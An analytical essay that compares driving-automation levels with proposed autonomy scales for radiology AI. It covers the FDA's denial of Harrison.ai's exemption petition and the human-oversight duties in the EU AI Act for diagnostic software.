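Letting X-rays wait also creates a backlog. Suppose a department takes 500 X-rays a day and has planned its staffing around software that reports 200 of them on its own. If the software fails for a day and each X-ray takes a radiologist two minutes to report, the department needs another 400 minutes of a radiologist's time, almost a full working day.

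Handing over also protects only patients whose scans the software flags as doubtful. If the software wrongly clears a scan, nobody is asked to look at it.

### Failures that stay hidden

People notice a crash immediately, but a missed cancer may not cause symptoms for years, and the patient may die of something else first.

In the earlier screening example, software reading 100,000 mammograms delayed the diagnosis for five women whose cancers radiologists would have found. Suppose all five were diagnosed before the next screening round, as interval cancers. The control group of the Swedish MASAI trial had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a rate that would produce about 176 in this programme anyway. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about 13 (the square root of 176), so five more would not stand out.

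KevinMD's *AI in medicine vs aviation why the autopilot metaphor fails* (2026), an opinion piece about aviation rather than driving, adds that the causes of failure are harder to find in medicine. Investigators can usually trace a failure of aircraft automation to a cause such as a faulty sensor or a lapse in training. When medical care fails, the causes may include poor access to care, a patient's fear or financial pressure.

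This objection is weaker for software that reads images, because the scan stays in the archive. Years later, an investigator can run the same version of the software on the same image and ask several radiologists to read it. Few crashes leave such good evidence. The harder problem is finding out that a mistake occurred.

### One driver, several clinicians

J3016 describes three actors: the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. But a diagnosis usually involves a radiographer, a radiologist, the doctor who ordered the scan and the patient. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* calls this "distributed responsibility". Staff who position a patient may notice discomfort that a machine misses, and a patient can refuse an examination even when it is technically possible.

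Software that replaces the radiologist still leaves other people who might catch its mistakes, such as the doctor who ordered the scan. However, each of them may assume that someone else has looked carefully.

Driving has also become less of a one-person job. Assembly Magazine reports that the 2021 revision of J3016 added definitions for remote assistance and remote driving. At level 3, the person who must be ready to take over can be outside the car. A system that sometimes needs that person to take over is at level 3 even if nobody is in the driver's seat. Hospitals could apply the same rule to software that depends on an off-site radiologist.

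The comparison is less useful for decisions about treatment. J3016 leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task, but in medicine "the destination itself may be contested", according to the KevinMD piece. For example, an older patient with a slow-growing tumour may prefer not to treat it. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 article in a radiology journal, describes a Microsoft system that prepares cases for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists discuss a patient's cancer. The system cut preparation from hours to minutes, but clinicians reported that it could not replace the discussion.

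### Noticing that conditions have changed

Level 3 and 4 cars must monitor their operating domain and not drive outside it. A camera can detect heavy rain, and a map shows where the motorway ends. Medical software can check some of its limits in a similar way, but others cannot be detected from a single scan.

| Change | Can software detect it from one scan? | What a hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
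| Patient younger than the age limit | Yes, from the patient's details | Send the scan to a radiologist |
| New model of scanner | Usually, from the image file | Test the software on the new scanner first |
| Blurred image | Usually | Repeat the scan or send it to a radiologist |
| Fewer patients with the disease | No | Compare alerts with final diagnoses over several months |
| Different mix of patients | Rarely | Have radiologists read a sample, sorted by patient group |

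*Toward Autonomous Clinics* warns that software can get worse unnoticed after the patient population changes, which may lead to missed diagnoses. Shujaat adds that poorly calibrated software may give confident answers on unfamiliar cases, so a high confidence score does not prove that the patient is within the operating domain. According to *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, successful installation at a new site does not prove this either.

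A level 4 car still has its sensors when it has no driver, but replacing a radiologist with autonomous software removes the person most likely to notice that the software has left its operating domain. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about chest X-ray software, participants said that clinicians are the first to notice recurring errors or a shift in a system's behaviour, such as when software repeatedly mistakes nipple shadows or heart-monitor leads for disease.

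However, developers can build substitutes. IDx-DR checks the quality of each photograph, and Vara's monitoring system tracks results across a site. These measures cover much of what the table lists, although checks that need many patients will always be slower than a car's rain sensor.

### Radiologists as the standard

Engineers can compare a self-driving car with human drivers by counting crashes, and people rarely dispute whether a crash happened. Radiologists, however, often disagree about what a scan shows.

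This disagreement limits how accurate any software can appear. Suppose two expert panels each label 1,000 scans as normal or abnormal and disagree on 100. Whatever the software reports for each of those 100 scans, one panel will count it as wrong. Even perfect software would have an average error rate of at least 5% against the two panels.

Human error rates also vary with the task. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* cites estimates that radiologists miss 3–5% of findings in routine work and up to 30% of subtle or complex ones. It adds that, unlike AI, radiologists rarely report findings that do not exist. In the reader study described by Huang, Zhu and Ni, radiologists found AI and human reports almost equally likely to contain something that was not on the image, which suggests a smaller difference.

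Driving does not have a settled standard either. Rubens describes a talk in which Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, asked whether people would accept a self-driving car that was as safe as a human driver, or would want one twice as safe. In medicine, developers can sometimes use biopsies or later diagnoses instead of radiologists' opinions. This works well for cancer, but there may be no independent test for a minor change on a chest X-ray.

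### When a higher number looks like progress

Walach, writing in Radiology Today in 2018, thought the biggest lesson for radiology from the car industry was "step-by-step AI adoption". *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats its levels in a similar way. It adapts the driving and surgical robot levels into three for medical AI agents:

- At level 1, the agent responds to requests and a clinician confirms every decision.
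- At level 2, the agent divides up a task and chooses its own tools, and a clinician reviews the result before acting on it.
- No current system fully reaches level 3, but the paper describes some experimental radiology systems as "significant steps in this direction".

SAE International rejects this reading of its levels, but numbering them from 0 to 5 makes it an easy one to adopt, and many medical versions have encouraged it.

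A higher number also doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk, though people can read it that way. Tools that only give advice can still lead clinicians into error. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes experiments with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' results overall but led them to accept wrong suggestions on difficult cases.

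A narrow autonomous test can be safer than a broad assistive tool. In the earlier examples, the retinal software missed disease in 24 of every 1,000 patients, most of them at a stage where next year's test might still catch it in time. If radiologists corrected only half of the serious mistakes in AI drafts, they would sign 50 seriously wrong reports per 1,000. The drafting figures are invented, but they show that a hospital couldn't judge from the products' levels which one harms more patients.

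### Four functions and one number

The deeper objection is older than the medical scales. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way to decide which functions to automate, and how far. Their four functions are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also stressed that automation changes what people do, as well as replacing some of it.

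Applying the model to IDx-DR gives four different answers:

| Function | What the software does | What people do | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Checks picture quality and prompts for another try | Take the photographs | Low |
| Analysing it | Detects signs of disease and combines them into one result | Nothing | High |
| Choosing an action | Recommends a referral or another test in 12 months | Doctor decides whether to refer | Medium |
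| Carrying it out | Nothing | Refer, examine and treat the patient | None |

The "full automation" label in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* fits only the product's analysis. A robot that guides a dentist's drill along an approved path has almost the opposite profile, because it contributes little to the decision and much to carrying it out. Averaging autonomy across the two stages could give both products the same score, although only the robot can physically injure a patient.

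If each of the four functions had just three possible degrees of automation, there would be 81 combinations. Many would be unrealistic, but a six-level scale still has to put very different products on the same level.

Rating autonomy with a single number causes fewer problems for cars than for medical AI because seeing, deciding and acting are closely connected in driving. A car that steers itself in traffic has to do all three many times a second. In medicine, days may pass between the analysis and the action, and a different person may be responsible for each.

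Researchers already use the four functions to describe clinical AI. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review of software that checks patients' drug lists, treats collecting the list as gathering information, spotting discrepancies as analysis, and deciding what to do about them as choosing an action. Updating the records would be the fourth function, carrying out the action. A study of intensive care, *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, proposes level 3 automation for analysing medical data but only level 2 for diagnosis and prescribing. It argues that staff need to be free to react quickly when a patient's condition changes.

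The four-function model has weaknesses too. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a critic that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A profile of a drafting tool would list the functions the software performs, but it wouldn't show whether a tired radiologist would check the draft. The model may also be harder to apply consistently, since Lyell's two raters agreed less about the steps of a clinician's reasoning than about whether a clinician had to confirm the output.

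### Replacing the single label

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes a different set of four dimensions. For IDx-DR, the report would look something like this:

- **Robot:** there is none, because a member of staff operates the camera.
- **AI:** it detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy and recommends what to do next.
- **Workflow:** it runs from the photographs to the result without a clinician, then stops.
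- **People:** a doctor orders the test and makes the referral, and the manufacturer accepts liability by contract.

This is more useful than "level 3 or 4", especially the last line, which none of the numbered scales would provide. The paper also recommends that studies report how often people intervene, what triggers a handover and where the task ends. Hospitals could measure the intervention rate in daily use.

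Even so, the paper's own table of evidence gives a single label, "task-based autonomy", to a robot that scans the thyroid with ultrasound. Short labels make it easier to compare many products, and a hospital with 20 AI tools may not want to read a page about each.

Another approach is to describe each part of a product separately. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* lists functions that should not be treated as equivalent, including transcribing speech, importing measurements, suggesting findings, drafting the conclusion and flagging urgent scans. A reporting program might do all five. Radiologists can usually spot a transcription error in a sentence they dictated, but a missing finding is harder to notice. Shujaat also rates each function separately, but if a function's features point to different levels, it receives the highest level of delegated execution, which is cautious but hides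 the lower ratings.

### What is worth keeping

In J3016, a "usage specification" is the combination of a level and an operating domain. The medical scales reproduce the levels more carefully than the operating domain. The operating domain and the fallback are the most useful parts of the comparison, and neither requires a numbered level.

In medicine, a description of the fallback must state who takes over, what alerts them, how soon they must act and whether they have time for the extra work. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery, similarly recommends specifying each automated function's operating domain, handover plan and failure modes, as well as who may override it and who is accountable for supervising it.

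A description of Vara's software would have to state that radiologists can take over a whole site, but that nobody is available to step in when the software wrongly clears an individual mammogram.

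## Why has no regulator adopted a scale?

Regulators already use a product's label to limit the conditions in which it may be used, without assigning a numbered level. As of December 2026, no regulator appears to require companies to give diagnostic software an autonomy level, or to use one itself when deciding whether to authorise a product. This seems true of the FDA, the European Commission and its device coordination group, Britain's MHRA, and the agencies of Japan, South Korea and China. The World Health Organization, which advises governments on AI in health, does not appear to have endorsed a scale either.

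It is hard to prove that no regulator has adopted a scale. Regulators publish a great deal of guidance, some of it only in Japanese, Korean or Chinese, so a scale could appear in a document that few outsiders read. A scale with legal force would be harder to miss, because every company selling in the regulator's country would have to apply it.

### Near misses

The nearest thing to an official scale is a technical report on medical equipment "employing a degree of autonomy" from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2017), which writes standards for electrical equipment. It defines the term and guides manufacturers through risk management and usability work. Its contents list includes an annex of "exemplar methods" for classifying the degree of autonomy, so manufacturers get examples instead of one required scale. BSI's *PD IEC/TR 60601‑4‑1*, the catalogue entry for the British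 edition, describes the report as informative, so nobody has to follow it. The IEC also wrote it for equipment, including medical robots, while most radiology AI is standalone software.

The FDA's two-axis discussion paper on generative AI comes closer in one respect, because a regulator wrote it and it covers software. If the FDA turned it into policy, autonomy would become an official measure, but only in combination with how serious a wrong output would be.

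Other rules have only two categories. The FDA's four radiology device types leave the interpretation to a clinician, while its retinal type does not. Britain's radiation rules separate reports that a human operator has signed from reports that nobody has signed. European data protection law has special rules for fully automated decisions. None of these has an intermediate level, so a radiologist who studies every scan falls into the same category as one who signs a draft after a glance.

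### Documented and inferred reasons

No regulator appears to have published its reasons for not adopting a scale. The explanations below are therefore inferences, though the first two are based on documented practice.

The first reason is that, under both US and European law, agencies authorise one intended use at a time, so a level would add little. A hospital would learn nothing new from seeing "level 2" on the label of a triage program, and if the number conflicted with the intended use, the hospital would have to follow the intended use.

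A second reason is that official risk classes depend mainly on the disease and the decision. In the US, IDx-DR is in class II, and so is software that only marks spots for a radiologist. In Europe, Vara's product moved from assisting radiologists to replacing them on some scans, but The Next Web reports that its certificate for closing normal mammograms is in class IIb, the same class as the company's earlier certificates. Regulators deal with differences in autonomy by limiting how a product can be used and asking for different evidence.

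The other two explanations have less direct support. One is that the scales disagree and nobody has properly tested them. Vara's software ranges from level 2 to level 4 depending on the scale. A regulator has to treat competing companies alike and defend its decisions if one of them objects, which would be hard if two reviewers applied the same category differently. This is a good reason to be cautious, but there is no evidence that an agency tested a scale and rejected it on these grounds.

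The last explanation is that companies might treat authorisation at one level of an official scale as progress towards authorisation at the next. Radiologists' requests after the FDA's 2020 workshop give some idea of how they would have reacted to a scale. They wanted tests at many sites and labels naming the compatible equipment. Both requests concern the operating domain, which a level number does not describe. Doctors did not ask the FDA for a scale in 2020, so its absence is less surprising.

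### The petition to skip review

The FDA's view of such shortcuts became much clearer in 2026, when it ruled on a proposal from Harrison.ai that did not involve levels. Under the proposal, any company with one cleared product could sell others without FDA review.

Harrison.ai submitted its petition on October 22, 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The company asked for a partial exemption from 510(k) clearance for all four radiology device types. In its press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, it estimates that the affected product codes make up about 15% of clearances on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices.

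The FDA published the conditions in the Federal Register (2025) on December 29:

- The company must already have a 510(k) clearance. To sell new triage software, it needed one for triage. For the other three types, a clearance for any of the three was enough.
- It must monitor the product after sale, be open about how the product works, and train users.
- All the existing rules on testing, labelling and quality systems still apply.

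Under these conditions, a company with FDA clearance for software that marks nodules on chest X-rays could have sold a program that rates breast lumps. It would still have had to test the program, but the FDA would not have checked the results before the program went on sale. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* notes that this could also give companies more freedom to choose their testing methods.

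Harrison.ai argued that American patients were missing out. According to AuntMinnie, its petition described the US regulatory route as burdensome and badly suited to fast-changing AI compared with Europe's. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. Both figures come from a company with products to sell, but its complaint about the US market is plausible, since its brain software detects far more findings abroad than its US labels allow.

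The FDA could not put off a decision on this petition the way it has on scales. Under a 2016 law, a petition of this kind counts as granted if the agency does not answer within 180 days of receiving it. The deadline would have been around April 20, 2026.

### What the commenters objected to

The FDA received 48 comments on the petition. Harrison.ai stresses that commenters broadly agreed that the US was behind other countries, while Carey reports that most opposed the petition. Both accounts can be true. RSNA (2026), for example, accepted that the petition had identified "legitimate challenges" but still urged the FDA to decline it.

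RSNA's main concern was that AI can fail without anyone noticing, by missing a finding or leaving an urgent scan in the queue. It also argued that one product's success is weak evidence that the next will work. A model trained on mammograms has learned from different patients and images than one trained to detect lung nodules on CT. The exemption would have covered new products as well as updates to existing ones.

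The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) neither supported nor opposed the petition outright. It passed on members' concerns and listed ten changes it wanted if the FDA granted the petition. Some members feared that companies would get an easy product cleared just to avoid review of harder ones. The ACR therefore wanted the earlier clearance to be for the same type of device, in a relevant area of medicine and with comparable technology. For example, it did not want clearance of a narrow program to let a company sell a broad foundation model without review.

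Other concerns were practical. Companies would choose the product code for an exempt device, so the ACR wanted the FDA to check their choices. Hospitals would lose the public summaries that the FDA releases after each clearance, which they use to compare products. Radiology practices would have to check the software, and they receive no dedicated payment for that work. Members also worried that an exemption could indirectly affect how courts judge a radiologist's liability.

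One of the ACR's suggestions would have loosened the rules. The ACR argued that the FDA might accept tests of the software alone, instead of reader studies, if only doctors qualified to read the images without help could use it. The history of mammography software is a reason for caution, because its users were also qualified radiologists.

That history was central to the third comment, *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), from the National Center for Health Research, a think tank in Washington. The center pointed out that the older software had spread widely before there was good evidence that it helped. It opposed broad exemptions and wanted to limit any exemption to clearly low-risk tools with a narrow use. Software for urgent triage, such as stroke alerts, would normally stay under review. Most autonomy scales put a stroke alert near the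 bottom, but the center ranked it by the harm a delayed diagnosis could do to the patient.

### The refusal

The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026, in a 16-page letter. According to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*, the agency argued that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the law did not allow it.

According to Carey, much of the FDA's reasoning is that a past clearance does not show that a company is good at developing such products or would use the same methods next time. As evidence, the FDA said that over several years it had put every 510(k) application under one detection or diagnosis product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a similar product on the market.

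Harrison.ai cites the same figure as evidence that the FDA's expectations are the problem. If everyone fails at first, including experienced companies, the standard may be unclear or unreasonable. That could be right, but the figure alone can't settle it, because it covers a single product code and does not show whether the problems would have harmed patients. Whatever the reason for the holds, the figure does count against the petition's central assumption that a company with one clearance will submit a sound application the next time.

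The FDA also disagreed that users would notice when something went wrong. One of its Federal Register criteria for exempting a device is that users can readily detect changes that affect safety before they cause harm, unless the changes would not materially increase the risk. The FDA argued that nobody may know the true answer for an individual patient until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis.

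The agency also objected to the monitoring plans. Each company would have judged the risk of its own product and designed a plan to match, and the petition included no way for the FDA to evaluate those plans.

As an alternative, the FDA suggested predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future updates in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. Harrison.ai replied that this does not solve its main problem, which is the amount of evidence needed to get a product that covers many findings onto the market. RSNA wanted to make the plans compulsory and to let radiologists report problems directly to the FDA.

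All four device types in the petition leave the final decision to a clinician, so they belong at or near the bottom of any autonomy scale. An obvious use for an official scale is deciding which products need less scrutiny, for example by exempting everything up to level 2 on the DeepTek scale. The FDA has rejected a narrower version of that idea, limited to companies with a previous clearance, and would probably reject the broader one for the same reasons. Its refusal does not show what it would think of a scale that only described products and did not affect their review.

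### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law comes closest to tying requirements to a system's level of autonomy. The AI Act treats most diagnostic AI as high-risk, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. This oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the hospital to carry out.

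Article 14 also lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies the list to two kinds of mammography software.

| People must be able to | Software that marks suspicious spots | Software that closes normal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its limits and watch for faults | Radiologist notices bad marks while reading | Staff follow figures for the whole site |
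| Keep automation bias in mind | Radiologist, on every scan | Whoever reviews those figures |
| Interpret the output correctly | Radiologist compares the mark with the image | Nobody interprets a closed scan at the time |
| Disregard or reverse an output | Radiologist ignores the mark | Someone has to reopen the scan first |
| Stop the system safely | Radiologist turns off the marks | Site goes back to reading every scan |

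Nothing on the list requires a person to check every result. In the same article, the legislators wrote such a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for diagnostic software. At least two people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The fourth row is the hardest to satisfy for software that works alone. A hospital can reopen any closed mammogram, but staff would need a reason to pick a particular one out of tens of thousands. Whether being able to reopen cases is enough depends on how strictly authorities read "as appropriate and proportionate".

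Regulators have some time to decide. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028, a year after the AI Act was originally due to apply in full. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the date.

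Some products may stay outside the rules for longer. Under the European Union's amended text, software already on the market by August 2028 is covered only if its design changes significantly after that. The first sale counts for the whole model, so a hospital could buy an unchanged version in 2029 and the new duties would not apply. Software intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which could matter for publicly run screening programmes. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where it can limit the Act's requirements, including the oversight duty in Article 14, because product law already gives equivalent protection. That duty could therefore be narrowed for medical devices before it takes effect.

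### Does the Act ban autonomous diagnosis?

In January 2025, Ungureanu and colleagues wrote that the AI Act "does not accept the autonomous activity" of medical AI, and that people must verify and correct its results. Twenty months later, Vara received a certificate for software that closes mammogram cases without a radiologist reading the images.

The two are compatible because a notified body issued the certificate under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, not the AI Act, and the Regulation does not require a doctor to read every image. ChestLink got its certificate in 2022, two years before the AI Act entered into force. The Act's oversight duty does not yet apply to either product. The Next Web points out that Vara has been inconsistent about this, writing in its press release that the Act "will require" oversight while its chief executive wrote in a post that it already does.

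The review also seems to overstate what the Act requires. Article 14 requires human oversight of the system, which can mean monitoring a site's results and being able to switch the software off. The review treats this as a duty to check each diagnosis. The review's own table is less strict. It requires radiologists' oversight at every level except the highest, where the software works alone.

Leiden University Medical Centre and others still support the stricter reading of Article 14, and national laws may require a doctor's confirmation even if the Act does not. Vara's certificate does not settle the question because the notified body was not applying Article 14. The question will become pressing in 2028, or when Vara next significantly changes its software after that.

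### What an official scale would need

Europe has the strongest reason to adopt a scale. Article 14 of the EU AI Act ties human oversight to a system's "level of autonomy" but gives no way to measure it, so each company will have to choose its own method, and inspectors will have to judge whether it is right. The Commission has to write guidelines on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and defining a short set of levels in them would give companies and inspectors the same starting point.

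Hospitals and patients would benefit too, since few patients will read an intended-use statement. The ACR has complained that these statements are sometimes vague even about who the user is. It suggested publishing a summary, or "model card", of each exempt device on a central website. An autonomy level could be one line on such a card for every device, next to the operating domain and the fallback.

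Such a scale would need to meet several conditions that the existing ones do not:

- **Someone other than the manufacturer confirms the level.** Carmakers assign their own SAE levels. A company that wanted to sound advanced, or to avoid scrutiny, would have a reason to choose a convenient one.
- **Each function gets its own level.** A program that drafts reports and also sends triage alerts would have two.
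- **A higher or lower level does not change the evidence required by itself.** Otherwise companies would argue about the number, as some ACR members expected them to do with clearances.
- **The level changes when the work changes.** Suppose radiologists stop reading the mammograms that Vara's software tags as normal. The code may be the same as the day before, but the level should be higher, and the hospital would have to report the change.

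The regulator would also have to test the scale before using it. Two reviewers who had not helped design the scale could each rate the 255 or more radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025. At half an hour per device, this would take them roughly 255 hours in total, which is little work compared with a single reader study. Almost all of these devices are assistive, though, so agreement on them would be little evidence that reviewers can apply the upper levels consistently. The reviewers would also need to rate the retinal programs, ChestLink and Vara's software, which are the products they are most likely to disagree on.
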